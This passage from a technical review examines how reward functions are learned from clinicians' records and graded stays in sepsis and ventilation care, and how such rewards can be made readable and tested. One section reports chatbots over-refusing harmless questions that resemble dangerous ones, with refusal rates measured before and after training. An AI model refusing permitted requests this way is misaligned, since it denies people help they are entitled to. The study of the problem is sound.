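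In another group of patients, treatment succeeds in 40% of cases and waiting in 50%. Waiting is now better by 0.1 if the reward is for normal pressure, but treating is still better by 0.5 if the reward is for treating. A policy trained on the second reward would keep treating these patients, even though they do better without treatment.

Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action has different outcome probabilities in the new setting, data from the old setting put no limit on that action's average reward in the new one. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even with a small difference in outcome probabilities, two rewards that both fit the old data perfectly can be as much as 1 apart in the new setting, on a distance measure that runs from 0 to 1. They found the same for a change in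 the discount factor.

The blood-pressure example shows why a small change can have such a large effect. One can modify the reward for normal pressure by adding 20 points whenever treatment works and subtracting 80 whenever it fails. With 80% success, these amounts average out to exactly zero, so the doctors' predicted behaviour stays the same. With 79% success, they lower the average reward for treatment by 1 point, and waiting becomes the better choice.

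No doctor has such a reward, and the theorems are about the worst case. They rule out a guarantee that a learned reward will work well in a second hospital, but it may still do so. A developer can exclude the strange rewards by assuming, for instance, that only the patient's condition counts. This would also exclude the reward for the act of treating, but it would ignore any harm from treatment that the recorded state does not capture, such as discomfort. The assumption is therefore a medical judgment, and clinicians should review it.

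### What clinical records add to the problem

The seven weights mentioned earlier come from *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019). The researchers used 707 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III in which patients received the sedative propofol, and held back 141 of them for testing. At each step, the policy chose whether the patient should be on a ventilator and one of four levels of sedation. The learned weights were 0.26, 0.06, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.02. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy with all seven weights equal, at about 0.14.

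The policy with the learned weights matched 53.9% of the clinicians' combined decisions, and the policy with equal weights matched 53.5%. Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and less time on the ventilator, but a difference of 0.4 percentage points is little evidence for that over the view that doctors weigh all seven factors equally. The records did exclude some rewards, since policies trained on three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of decisions. Riachi and colleagues suggest that the components may be correlated, because a failed attempt to remove the breathing tube both disturbs vital signs and leads to more hours on the ventilator. The formula as printed also adds points for every step on the ventilator, although the text calls this component a cost. This may be a misprint, but a reader cannot tell which sign was used in training.

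A deeper problem is that clinicians' mistakes can look like preferences. A decision depends on what the doctor wants, what the doctor believes each treatment will do, and how well the doctor acts on both. According to *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), we cannot infer anything useful from behaviour without some assumption about how people decide. Suppose a doctor treats patients in the group where waiting works better. The doctor may value treatment for its own sake, or may want normal pressure and wrongly believe that treatment still succeeds 80% of the time. A new system ought to correct the mistaken belief, but an algorithm that assumes the doctor's beliefs are accurate would instead learn a preference for treatment and repeat the mistake.

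Hospital protocols can also mislead the algorithm. Where a protocol fixes the dose, the doctor's decision reflects the protocol and reveals little about how the doctor weighs benefits and harms. Riachi and colleagues suggest letting the reward vary between doctors or hospitals. For example, a doctor who treats early may prefer prevention, and one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk. If a developer pools all the records instead, the learned reward may be a compromise that matches nobody's goals.

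Other influences on a decision may be missing from the record. Yu and colleagues first tried a simpler algorithm, which never settled on a policy. They attributed this to features such as length of stay, which depend on things like bed shortages. If a doctor takes a patient off the ventilator because the unit needs the bed, the algorithm may infer that the doctor gives high priority to shortening ventilator time. Difficult cases can also distort the result. If the algorithm lacks the probability of each outcome, it may treat a bad outcome in a very sick patient as evidence of what the doctor wanted. Yu and colleagues avoided some of these cases by excluding patients who were not successfully discharged, so their weights provide no evidence about how doctors treat patients who die.

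Skalse and Abate studied which errors in the model of doctors' choices are harmless. If a developer assumes that doctors choose better actions exponentially more often, the learned reward still leads to the best policies as long as doctors take every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. But this condition fails where standard practice is wrong, which is also where a new system could help most. For example, if most doctors start a drug too late, the most common decision is not the best one.

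Training often fails to find the best policy, so a developer may also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. In that case, the only harmless error is a wrong value of $\alpha$. If the developer assumes that doctors are perfect, no error is harmless. Wrong outcome probabilities and a wrong discount factor are harmful under all the standard models. Both errors are likely in medicine. Developers estimate the probabilities from incomplete records, and Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research suggesting that people do not discount at a constant rate.

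### Ways to narrow the range of rewards

Data from a second setting can remove most of the ambiguity. In the blood-pressure example, a doctor who wants normal pressure would treat 47.5% of patients in the second group, while a doctor who values treatment would still treat 62%. Cao and colleagues proved that if two settings share the same reward but differ enough in their outcome probabilities or discount factors, their data determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which does not affect any decision. In the 750-state example, equating the rewards from the two settings gives 18,750 equations in 1,500 unknowns. If no reward fits both settings, one of the assumptions is false.

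Suitable hospitals are hard to find. If they are too similar, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the reward. Doctors at very different hospitals may well follow different protocols and have different goals. When the same dose has different effects at different hospitals on patients in the same recorded state, something outside the record must differ between the hospitals, and the doctors may know about it and allow for it in their decisions.

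Asking clinicians for their preferences can settle some questions that observing their behaviour cannot. A developer could ask them to compare a patient who recovers normal blood pressure without treatment with one whose pressure stays low after treatment. Clinicians who care about normal pressure will usually choose the first patient, while those who value treatment itself will usually choose the second. Asking which of two doses is better for a patient helps less because the answer, like behaviour, depends on both the clinician's goals and their beliefs about what each dose will do.

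The favourable results for comparisons in the table assume that judges make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and real judges may not. A clinician who reads about a completed stay knows how it ended, and may judge a reasonable decision harshly because the patient died. It's also unclear whether the clinicians who judge the cases share the patients' goals.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to each of a range of possible rewards. The developer starts with prior probabilities, set before seeing the data, and updates them using the doctors' decisions. The version described earlier trains a policy for every candidate reward, which can take thousands of training runs. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids this by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward,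 the other gives the value of each action, and a constraint keeps them consistent.

They tested the method on daily MIMIC-III records, first on whether to ventilate a patient and then on ventilation and antibiotics together. It predicted clinicians' decisions at least as well as competing methods. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so this was the only available test on real patients, and Yu and colleagues' results show that matching decisions can reveal little about the reward. In an artificial grid world where the true reward was known, the method was most uncertain in places the demonstrations had not covered. This is useful in medicine because developers need to know which kinds of patients the records hardly include.

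The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell. This is intuitive, as Chan and van der Schaar note. But the reward is for giving a treatment, like the 0.5 points in the blood-pressure example, so it might transfer poorly to patients whom ventilation does not help.

A Bayesian method cannot resolve true ambiguity either. When two rewards predict exactly the same decisions, the data leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the reward for normal pressure, the odds are still 9 to 1 after data from a million patients. A reader could easily mistake the 90% probability for a finding, although it comes entirely from the prior.

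### What a developer should report

The report should begin with the assumptions that the data could not test. These include the model of how doctors or judges choose, the discount factor, the source of the outcome probabilities, and any prior or restriction that favours some rewards over others. For each, the developer should give a medical reason and show how the reward changes under a reasonable alternative.

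The developer should then present several rewards that fit the data about equally well, train a policy on each, and compare the recommendations patient by patient. Measuring how often each policy agrees with clinicians cannot replace this comparison. Yu and colleagues' two policies matched the clinicians 53.9% and 53.5% of the time, but those figures would be consistent with the policies agreeing with each other in anywhere from 7.4% to 99.6% of cases. Nearly all the disagreement would be about sedation, because both policies matched more than 99% of the ventilation decisions.

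For a sepsis system, the report should state how often the plausible rewards lead to different doses of fluid or vasopressor, how large the differences are, and whether they are concentrated among the sickest patients. The developer should repeat the comparison with outcome probabilities from the hospitals that will use the system, since rewards that lead to the same doses in the original data may not do so there. Where the differences matter clinically, the developer can ask clinicians to compare cases chosen to distinguish between the rewards. If that does not settle the question, the system should show the competing doses or give no recommendation for those patients.

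## Choosing a reward model that people can read

To help choose among reward models that fit the same records, clinicians must be able to see what each one rewards. A developer can restrict the model to a form people can read, such as a table of scores, or train an unrestricted neural network and explain it afterwards.

A readable reward is its own explanation, so nobody has to test whether the explanation is faithful. However, limiting the reward to a readable form may make it less accurate. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) gives this as the reason for leaving the reward opaque and explaining it after training.

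The reward may be easier to understand than the policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that a goal can be simple even when the means are complicated. For example, a passenger going to the airport in an unfamiliar city may know where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns.

### Scores for ranges of vital signs

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, tried to recover the goals of doctors who treat low blood pressure in intensive care. The doctors they interviewed tended to sort measurements into ranges, such as acceptable or concerning, so the researchers looked for a reward based on such ranges. They used the records of 16,502 MIMIC-III patients, divided into 30-minute steps, and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

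Nobody can try new doses on past patients, so the method has to work from a fixed batch of records:

1. A neural network learns to imitate the doctors. On patients held back for testing, it chooses the same action as the doctor 73.69% of the time. This is the starting policy.
2. The policy treats simulated patients. To simulate the effect of a dose, the program finds similar recorded patients who received that dose and takes the next state of one of them.
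3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the simulated steps from the real ones.
4. The program raises the reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as real and lowers it for the others.
5. The policy trains on the new reward, and the program returns to step 2.

The reward has two parts, a score for the patient's state and a potential-shaping term. The shaping term does not affect the best policy, so only the score has to be readable. The score depends on five measurements chosen with clinicians: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). The algorithm divides each measurement into low, medium and high ranges and learns the boundaries. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own score. A penalty on the size of the scores pushes most of them close to zero, which leaves about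 73 for a doctor to read.

The policy trained with this table matched 64.43% of the doctors' actions, compared with 71.08% when a neural network replaced the table. Most of the mismatches were at higher doses, possibly because five measurements are too few to describe extreme cases. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also tried to summarise the neural reward with a decision tree of 243 leaves. The tree's typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Always guessing zero would give an error of at most 1, so a doctor would have learned very little about the neural reward from the tree.

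A practising intensive-care doctor then reviewed the table. He confirmed that these treatments aim to raise blood pressure and urine output, and the table's cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The boundary for low blood pressure, around 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. The scores for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also matched his idea of better health, although the treatments do not directly target them.

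He disagreed with some of the intermediate scores. In places the table penalised bad creatinine more than bad blood pressure, which seemed wrong to him because fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that these scores may be artefacts of an imperfect fit. Across repeated runs, the most extreme scores stayed much the same but the order of the intermediate ones changed, which supports this view. Developers could use the same check to mark unstable scores before a doctor sees them.

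One doctor's agreement is limited evidence, especially for goals as obvious as raising low blood pressure. A stronger test would include some tables with deliberately altered scores and check whether the doctor notices. The records must also cover enough of the doctors' decisions, as *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* notes about inverse reinforcement learning in general.

### Curves for predicted outcomes

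Doctors give a drug because of what they expect it to do. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert’s Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, therefore applied the reward to the patient's predicted condition after treatment. Their reward is a sum of curves:

$$r = \sum_j f_j(x'_j)$$

Here $x'_j$ is the predicted value of measurement $j$ in the next two-hour window, and $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can inspect separately from the others. The model uses 29 measurements. A linear reward, such as the one with seven weights in Yu and colleagues, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so it cannot express that body temperature should stay between 36 and 38 degrees.

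The method first trains a network to predict which treatment a doctor would choose. A second network then learns to predict the patient's next state under each treatment. Sicker patients get more drugs and also do worse, so an uncorrected model could make the drugs look harmful. The method corrects for this by weighting each record by the overall frequency of the treatment divided by its probability for that patient. For example, if doctors give a high dose in 10% of all windows, a high-dose record gets a weight of 0.2 if the patient had a 50% chance of receiving that dose, and a weight of 2 if the chance was 5%. The correction works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

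The rest resembles the previous method, with a policy and a discriminator that train against each other, but here the discriminator contains the additive reward. Chang and colleagues applied it to 9,404 MIMIC-III stays. They also tested it in a simplified sepsis simulator, where they set the true reward themselves and gave the method the correct outcome probabilities:

| Reward model | Agreement with doctors, real records | Total reward earned, simulator |
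|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.8% | −6.45 |
| Additive | 74.7% | −0.89 |
| Neural network | 74.4% | −0.95 |

The true reward in these simulations was additive, and the best possible policy earned −0.88. When the true reward was linear, all three did about equally well.

On the real records, the additive reward rose as mean blood pressure passed 65, fell above 100, and dropped sharply once lactate exceeded 2. These patterns matched a reward that clinicians designed by hand. The linear reward matched doctors' actions just as often, but it rose with higher lactate, lower systolic blood pressure and deeper coma. Its policy prescribed only fluids and no vasopressors.

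The additive reward wrongly gave high scores to a systolic pressure of about 200, to low blood oxygen and to a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues regard the first two as artefacts, and they attribute the one for systolic pressure to the type of curve, which stays flat at the extremes. Training a policy on this reward would not teach it to avoid a dangerously high pressure. However, a doctor can see the problem on the plot and a developer can correct that one curve, which would be much harder with a neural network.

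Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of any of these rewards. Early in training, the method pulls the policy towards imitating the doctors. Without this pull, the additive model's agreement fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from imitation, so a wrong reward can also produce high agreement.

### Why correlated measurements give different explanations

Chang and colleagues attribute the linear model's reversed signs to correlated measurements. To see how this can happen, suppose a reward uses only blood pressure $b$ and urine output $u$, each measured as a distance from its typical value. In the records, the two always rise and fall together. Reward A is $b$, and reward B is $2u - b$.

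| Patient | $b$ | $u$ | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, low urine output | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Typical values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High pressure, high urine output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High pressure, failing kidneys | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The first three patients are like those in the records, and both rewards give them the same scores, so the two rewards are equally accurate. But A depends only on blood pressure, while B increases with urine output and decreases with blood pressure. Each of these explanations is faithful to its formula, so no test of faithfulness can choose between them. The difference matters for the fourth patient, whom A scores as healthy and B as very ill.

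Real measurements are never perfectly correlated, but when they nearly are, a little noise can determine which reward the algorithm finds. Patients in whom these measurements diverge are therefore good cases for clinicians to compare. Developers can also prevent a measurement from affecting the reward in an implausible direction, for instance by requiring that the reward never fall as low blood pressure returns to normal.

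### Named concepts in reward models for language

A medical chatbot's answer has no short list of measurements, so readable reward models for language first have to create one. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten named concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

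$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

One network gives the answer a score $c_k$ on each concept, and another sets each concept's weight $w_k$ based on the question. Safety could count for more in a question about an overdose than in a request to shorten a leaflet.

People can read the sum, but an opaque network produces each concept score. The language model GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels from the same ten concepts, so the data could not include a preference that depended on anything else. Preference accuracy was similar for every method of choosing which concept labels to collect, but they did not compare their model with an opaque reward model. They also warn of leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name does not suggest. For example, a "readability" score might partly encode whether an answer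 is correct.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also puts a readable final layer on an opaque language model, this one adding up a small number of non-negative factors. The resulting reward model outperformed a conventional Bradley-Terry model, even when 40% of the preference labels were noisy. A reader can see how much each factor contributed but still has to find out what the factor detects.

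### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find candidate concepts without a predefined list. It is a network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They discarded the later layers and made the reward a weighted sum of the active features. Their 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. Replacing the trained dictionary with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the dictionary contributed to accuracy.

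The evidence for the features' names is weaker. GPT-4o wrote each name after reading texts that activated the feature. The feature named for ethical considerations also responds to a routine closing line that invites further questions. Another, named for derogatory and offensive content, responds to advice about living frugally and using aliases. If a chatbot's reward included the ethical considerations feature, a developer might think the reward favored ethical answers when it partly favored polite endings.

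Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one feature they had linked to safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed elsewhere. This shows that the feature is active mainly on those answers, but it might be responding to the typical wording of a refusal rather than to safety itself.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, ranked dictionary features by how much more often they were active in good answers than in bad ones, or the reverse. They took the top 128 of each kind and trained a small network on the corresponding 256 directions. They compared this with the language model's full internal activity and with random directions:

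| Input to the reward model | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal activity | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected dictionary directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions lose almost no accuracy, but random directions are within three points of them in accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the selected directions are meaningful.

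*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the standard tests of interpretability. It compared fully trained dictionaries with ones in which the features' directions or activity patterns were partly random. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers edited the model's behaviour through the features, the scores were 0.73 for the partly random dictionaries and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. A developer who reports an interpretability score should therefore also report the score of a partly random dictionary.

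### Preference labels with a recorded derivation

Another option is to make the training data readable instead of the reward. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) does this for a chatbot's answers to sensitive questions. A language model records facts about each question and answer, such as the topic, whether the question asks for a specific method, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which answer is better.

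Suppose someone asks for a method of self-harm. One rule classifies a refusal as justified, another classifies a substantive answer as harmful compliance, and the ranking puts the refusal higher. Anyone who disputes the resulting label can identify the fact, rule or ranking they disagree with.

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, proved that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same answer. It did not prove that the rules are right or complete, and no rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of facts. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 training labels from the stored records without calling the language model again.

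To test whether the recorded facts are true, Lyu and Rahmani compared them with the judgments of six people on 200 questions. Where the model gave a usable answer and the raters had a clear majority view, it agreed with the majority on the topic in 79% of cases, on requests for a specific method in 94%, and on requests for step-by-step instructions in 76%. It gave no usable answer for eight questions, all among the 22 harmful questions about self-harm. That is a failure rate of 4% overall but 36% in this group, where errors could be especially dangerous. Nobody checked the facts about the answers. Using facts about the questions from two other language models reversed 46 of the 465 labels with one model and 40 with the other.

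The researchers trained a chatbot directly on these labels, without a separate reward model. After training, it refused 40.8% of harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, down from 45.2%, and 85.0% of toxic questions, down from 86.1%. In a separate comparison, labels from the same language model acting as a direct judge led to a refusal rate 5.1 percentage points higher for harmless questions, with no detectable difference for toxic ones.

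The same approach could make Tan and colleagues' graded discharge summaries easier to audit. A language model would record facts such as survival, dialysis at discharge and preventable decline, and written rules would turn these facts into a grade. A doctor could then dispute the rule for dialysis without rereading thousands of summaries.

### Explaining an opaque reward and testing the explanation

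Feature attribution assesses how much each input contributes to a score. Saliency maps are a common form. A gradient map shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. An occlusion map is made by blurring parts of an image and recording the change in the reward. Michaud and colleagues tried both on rewards learned for simple games. They also tried several other attribution methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, but these did poorly.

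In one game, a player earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. The gradient map suggested that the learned reward did not depend on where the goal had been before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 1 point whenever no goal was visible, since a player who reaches the goal covers it. When they removed the goal from the image, the learned reward was close to 1 when it should have been 0.

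In the game Seaquest, the map highlighted the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier. A clinical reward could rely on a similar shortcut, such as whether a doctor ordered a test instead of the test's result.

Such a discovery does not always mean the policy will be bad. In a two-goal version of the first game, the learned reward gave very different scores from the true reward, but policies trained on the two performed almost equally well. Attribution shows which inputs affect the score, but the developer still has to find out whether that changes treatment. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested saliency maps on game-playing policies and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

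A deletion test checks whether an input named in an explanation affects the score. If the explanation attributes a low sepsis reward to high lactate, the tester replaces the lactate value with a normal one, and the score should rise. Replacing an input described as unimportant should have little effect. The replacement values have to be plausible. In the earlier example, setting the first patient's urine output to the typical value changes reward B from −1 to +1, but that combination of pressure and urine output never occurs in the records. Taking replacement values from similar patients is safer.

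*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a two-way version of this test to three reward models for language. Each explanation names a behaviour that the model supposedly rewards, such as giving a concrete example. A rewriting step adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations from an earlier contrastive method passed both parts in 19–23% of cases, and those written by GPT-4o did so in 35–38%. Explainers trained for the paper on the results of such tests reached 38–48%. Even with the best explainer, more than half of the explanations failed, although some may have failed because the rewriting changed something else in the answer.

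A randomisation test replaces the reward model's learned weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot be describing what the model learned. A developer can also retrain the model on shuffled preference labels. If the explanation method still finds sensible medical priorities in that model, it is probably reflecting the inputs or the reader's expectations.

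### Which form to choose

The case for a readable reward is strong in sepsis dosing because the inputs are a few dozen measurements with known medical meanings, and the additive model lost no measurable agreement with doctors. The table of ranges lost almost seven percentage points of agreement, but unlike the additive model, which sums separate curves, it can represent combinations, such as low urine output mattering more when lactate is high. If clinicians think only a few pairs of measurements matter in combination, a developer can add those pairs to the additive model.

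Opaque models make more sense for images, raw monitor signals and free text, where the individual inputs mean little to a reader. For a chatbot, named concepts suit a developer who knows which priorities the reward should have and can pay clinicians to label them. Sparse autoencoder features are more useful to a developer searching for priorities that nobody intended. Reward models built on either can match conventional ones on benchmarks, partly because an opaque network still does most of the computation. Recorded derivations are most useful when experts disagree about which answers are better and need to find out why.

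To find out how much accuracy a readable reward loses, a developer can train a neural reward on the same data and include it in the patient-by-patient comparison of recommendations. If the neural reward uses a medically important factor that the readable one lacks, the developer can often add that factor to the readable reward as another curve.

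## Testing the reward model before training on it

A developer could test a reward model by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) explains why this can mislead. The policy may perform badly under a good reward because training failed to find a better one, or perform well under a bad reward because the test never exposed the flaw. For example, suppose a learned reward correctly ranks full recovery first but ranks death above survival on dialysis. In patients who can recover fully, the policy aims for recovery and seems fine. The error appears only in patients who can't.

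Testing the reward itself can find such errors earlier and with less effort. The sepsis reward that Tan and colleagues learned from discharge summaries, published in April 2026, is a good example because they ran more of these tests than most developers do.

### Checking the grades

The reward depends on the grades that a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave to the 25,370 intensive-care stays. Tan and colleagues measured how well its grades matched those of the three clinicians who graded 150 of the summaries. The language model also scored how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment, so that training could give less weight to uninformative ones.

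| Measure | Two clinicians | Language model and a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Within one grade | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Weighted kappa, grade | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Weighted kappa, relevance to sepsis | 0.684 | 0.661 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The language model did almost as well as another clinician would have. But the high kappa for the grades is partly due to the scale. Grades 1 and 2 mean the patient died, grades 3 to 5 mean the patient survived, and the summary usually makes clear which happened. Suppose 15% of patients die, and two graders who know only who died each flip a coin to choose between 1 and 2 for those patients and between 4 and 5 for the survivors. Their kappa would be 0.82, and they would always be within one grade of each other. They would give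 the same grade only 50% of the time, so the 72.2% exact agreement is better evidence that the model can grade more than survival, though a separate kappa for survivors would be better still.

Agreement also can't show that the grades measure the quality of treatment, because a patient who received excellent care and died still gets a 1 or a 2.

### Shuffled labels and correlations with outcomes

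Next, the developer checks whether the reward learned anything from the grades. On stays held back from training, the average reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the grade. As a control, Tan and colleagues shuffled the grades at random among the stays and trained the reward again. They then correlated each stay's total reward with what happened to the patient, and did the same for simpler rewards:

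| Reward | Days without organ support | Hours until shock resolved | Death | Vasopressor dose | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Learned from shuffled grades | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

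The shuffled grades produced almost no correlation, so the training procedure alone does not explain the results. But shuffling removes the information about survival along with everything else in the summaries. A better control would shuffle the grades separately among survivors and among patients who died. If a reward model trained on those grades did as well as the original, the summaries would have added nothing beyond survival.

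A reward based on survival alone has a correlation with death of only −0.64, because a score with many values cannot correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. The learned reward's −0.57 is therefore close to the maximum. It means that if we pick one survivor and one patient who died at random, the survivor has the higher total reward about 95% of the time. This is surprisingly high for a reward that covers at most 72 hours of each stay, so an assessor should check whether something incidental, such as the number of windows in the record, reveals the outcome.

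Some of the other correlations result partly from the study's design. The language model was given each patient's discharge destination and told that going home generally reflects a good recovery, so a correlation with discharge destination is unsurprising. The count of days without organ support includes only days when the patient was alive, so it partly measures survival.

For external validation, Tan and colleagues used 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam. Some of the Boston measurements were missing there, so they trained a second reward on the measurements both hospitals had and applied it in Amsterdam without further tuning. This second reward had a correlation of 0.74 with days without organ support and −0.69 with death. This is good evidence that the method can produce a reward that is higher for patients who do well in another hospital and country. It is weaker evidence for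 the original reward, which they could not test there.

### Scores for different doses

A reward can correlate with good patient outcomes without indicating which treatment improves them. Body temperature also correlates with illness, but picking the antibiotic associated with the lowest temperatures in past records would be a poor way to choose a treatment.

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing the ranking of treatments when they kept patients' conditions fixed and plotted the reward for all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the reward fell as the doses rose. For those with a score above 15, it was higher for moderate treatment than for minimal treatment. These patterns are medically plausible, and such a plot can expose gross errors, such as a reward that is highest at the maximum vasopressor dose for patients with normal blood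 pressure.

But a plausible plot can still be wrong, because sicker patients get higher doses. Take a group of patients with identical records, half of whom look worse at the bedside in some way that nobody wrote down. Suppose the high dose helps everyone:

| Patients | Share given the high dose | Deaths with high dose | Deaths with low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look worse | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Look better | 20% | 10% | 15% |
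| Both groups together | 50% | 34% | 22% |

In the combined data, the high dose seems to raise mortality from 22% to 34%, although it lowers mortality in both groups. A reward learned from the graded stays would tend to penalise the high dose. The plot would then make less treatment look better, and a doctor who worries about overtreatment might well find this convincing.

A larger database or data from a second hospital would not necessarily correct the error, since doctors everywhere give more treatment to patients who look worse. Developers can test for it in a simulator where they know the true effect of each dose. They can also check the reward against randomised trials, in which chance rather than the doctor's impression determined the treatment.

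### The risks a reward accepts

Even if a reward captures the effects of treatment correctly, it may weigh them badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight quick checks for handwritten rewards that also work for learned ones. The simplest is to find two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and check whether the reward ranks them that way too. For driving, they compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published rewards they could calculate this for, seven gave the crash a higher total.

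A more demanding check finds the risk at which the reward is indifferent between a gamble and a safe option. If $A$ is losing the gamble, $B$ is the safe option and $C$ is winning, the required probability of winning, $p$, satisfies

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where $G$ is the total reward. Suppose a reward gives 0 points for staying parked, 10 for completing a 10-kilometre trip and −90 for crashing halfway. Then $p$ is 0.9, so the reward favours driving as long as at least nine trips succeed for each one that ends in a crash. Nine full trips and half of another make 95 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues compared such figures with American accident statistics. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the most cautious one would approve of a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimated for those teenagers.

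The same calculation works for the sepsis reward of Raghu and colleagues, which gives +15 for survival, −15 for death and about 1.52 points when lactate falls by one unit in a four-hour window. The safe option is certain survival with unchanged lactate, worth 15 points. The gamble lowers lactate by one unit but may kill the patient, so it is worth 16.52 points if the patient survives and −13.48 if the patient dies. Ignoring discounting, the two options are equal when the probability of survival, $p$, is 0.949. A policy that maximizes this reward would therefore accept a risk of death of up to about 5% to lower lactate by one unit.

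The acceptable risk of death also depends on how quickly lactate falls, in a way that makes no medical sense. If lactate falls by four units over four windows, the acceptable risk is 20%, but if the same fall happens in a single window, it is only 7%, because the tanh function limits the gain to 2 points.

For a learned reward, the developer can use real or constructed stays as $A$, $B$ and $C$. In the method of Tan and colleagues, the required gap in reward grows by the same amount for each extra grade. Suppose the total rewards end up evenly spaced, so that each stay's total equals its grade. Survival with new, lasting dialysis usually gets a 3, and death after a long decline gets a 2. Certain survival on dialysis would then have the same expected reward as a gamble with a one-third chance of good recovery (grade 5) and a two-thirds chance of death. Few patients would take that gamble.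 The actual reward in Tan and colleagues' method may be spaced differently, but the calculation would take an afternoon and is worth doing before training.

The check needs an agreed standard for acceptable risk, which clinicians and patients have to supply. It covers only the cases someone thinks to test, and it assumes that the treatments cause the outcomes in $A$, $B$ and $C$.

Several other checks by Knox and colleagues concern how the reward was designed. All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. A reward adjusted this way can end up fitted to one training algorithm and one test setting. Other warning signs are that the reward omits an outcome, such as passenger comfort, or counts one twice.

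### Questions for the people whose goals the reward should reflect

A tester might want a short exam that every acceptable reward passes and every unacceptable one fails, instead of calculating trade-offs case by case. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a policy $\varepsilon$-value aligned if, from every starting state, it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy under the human's own reward.

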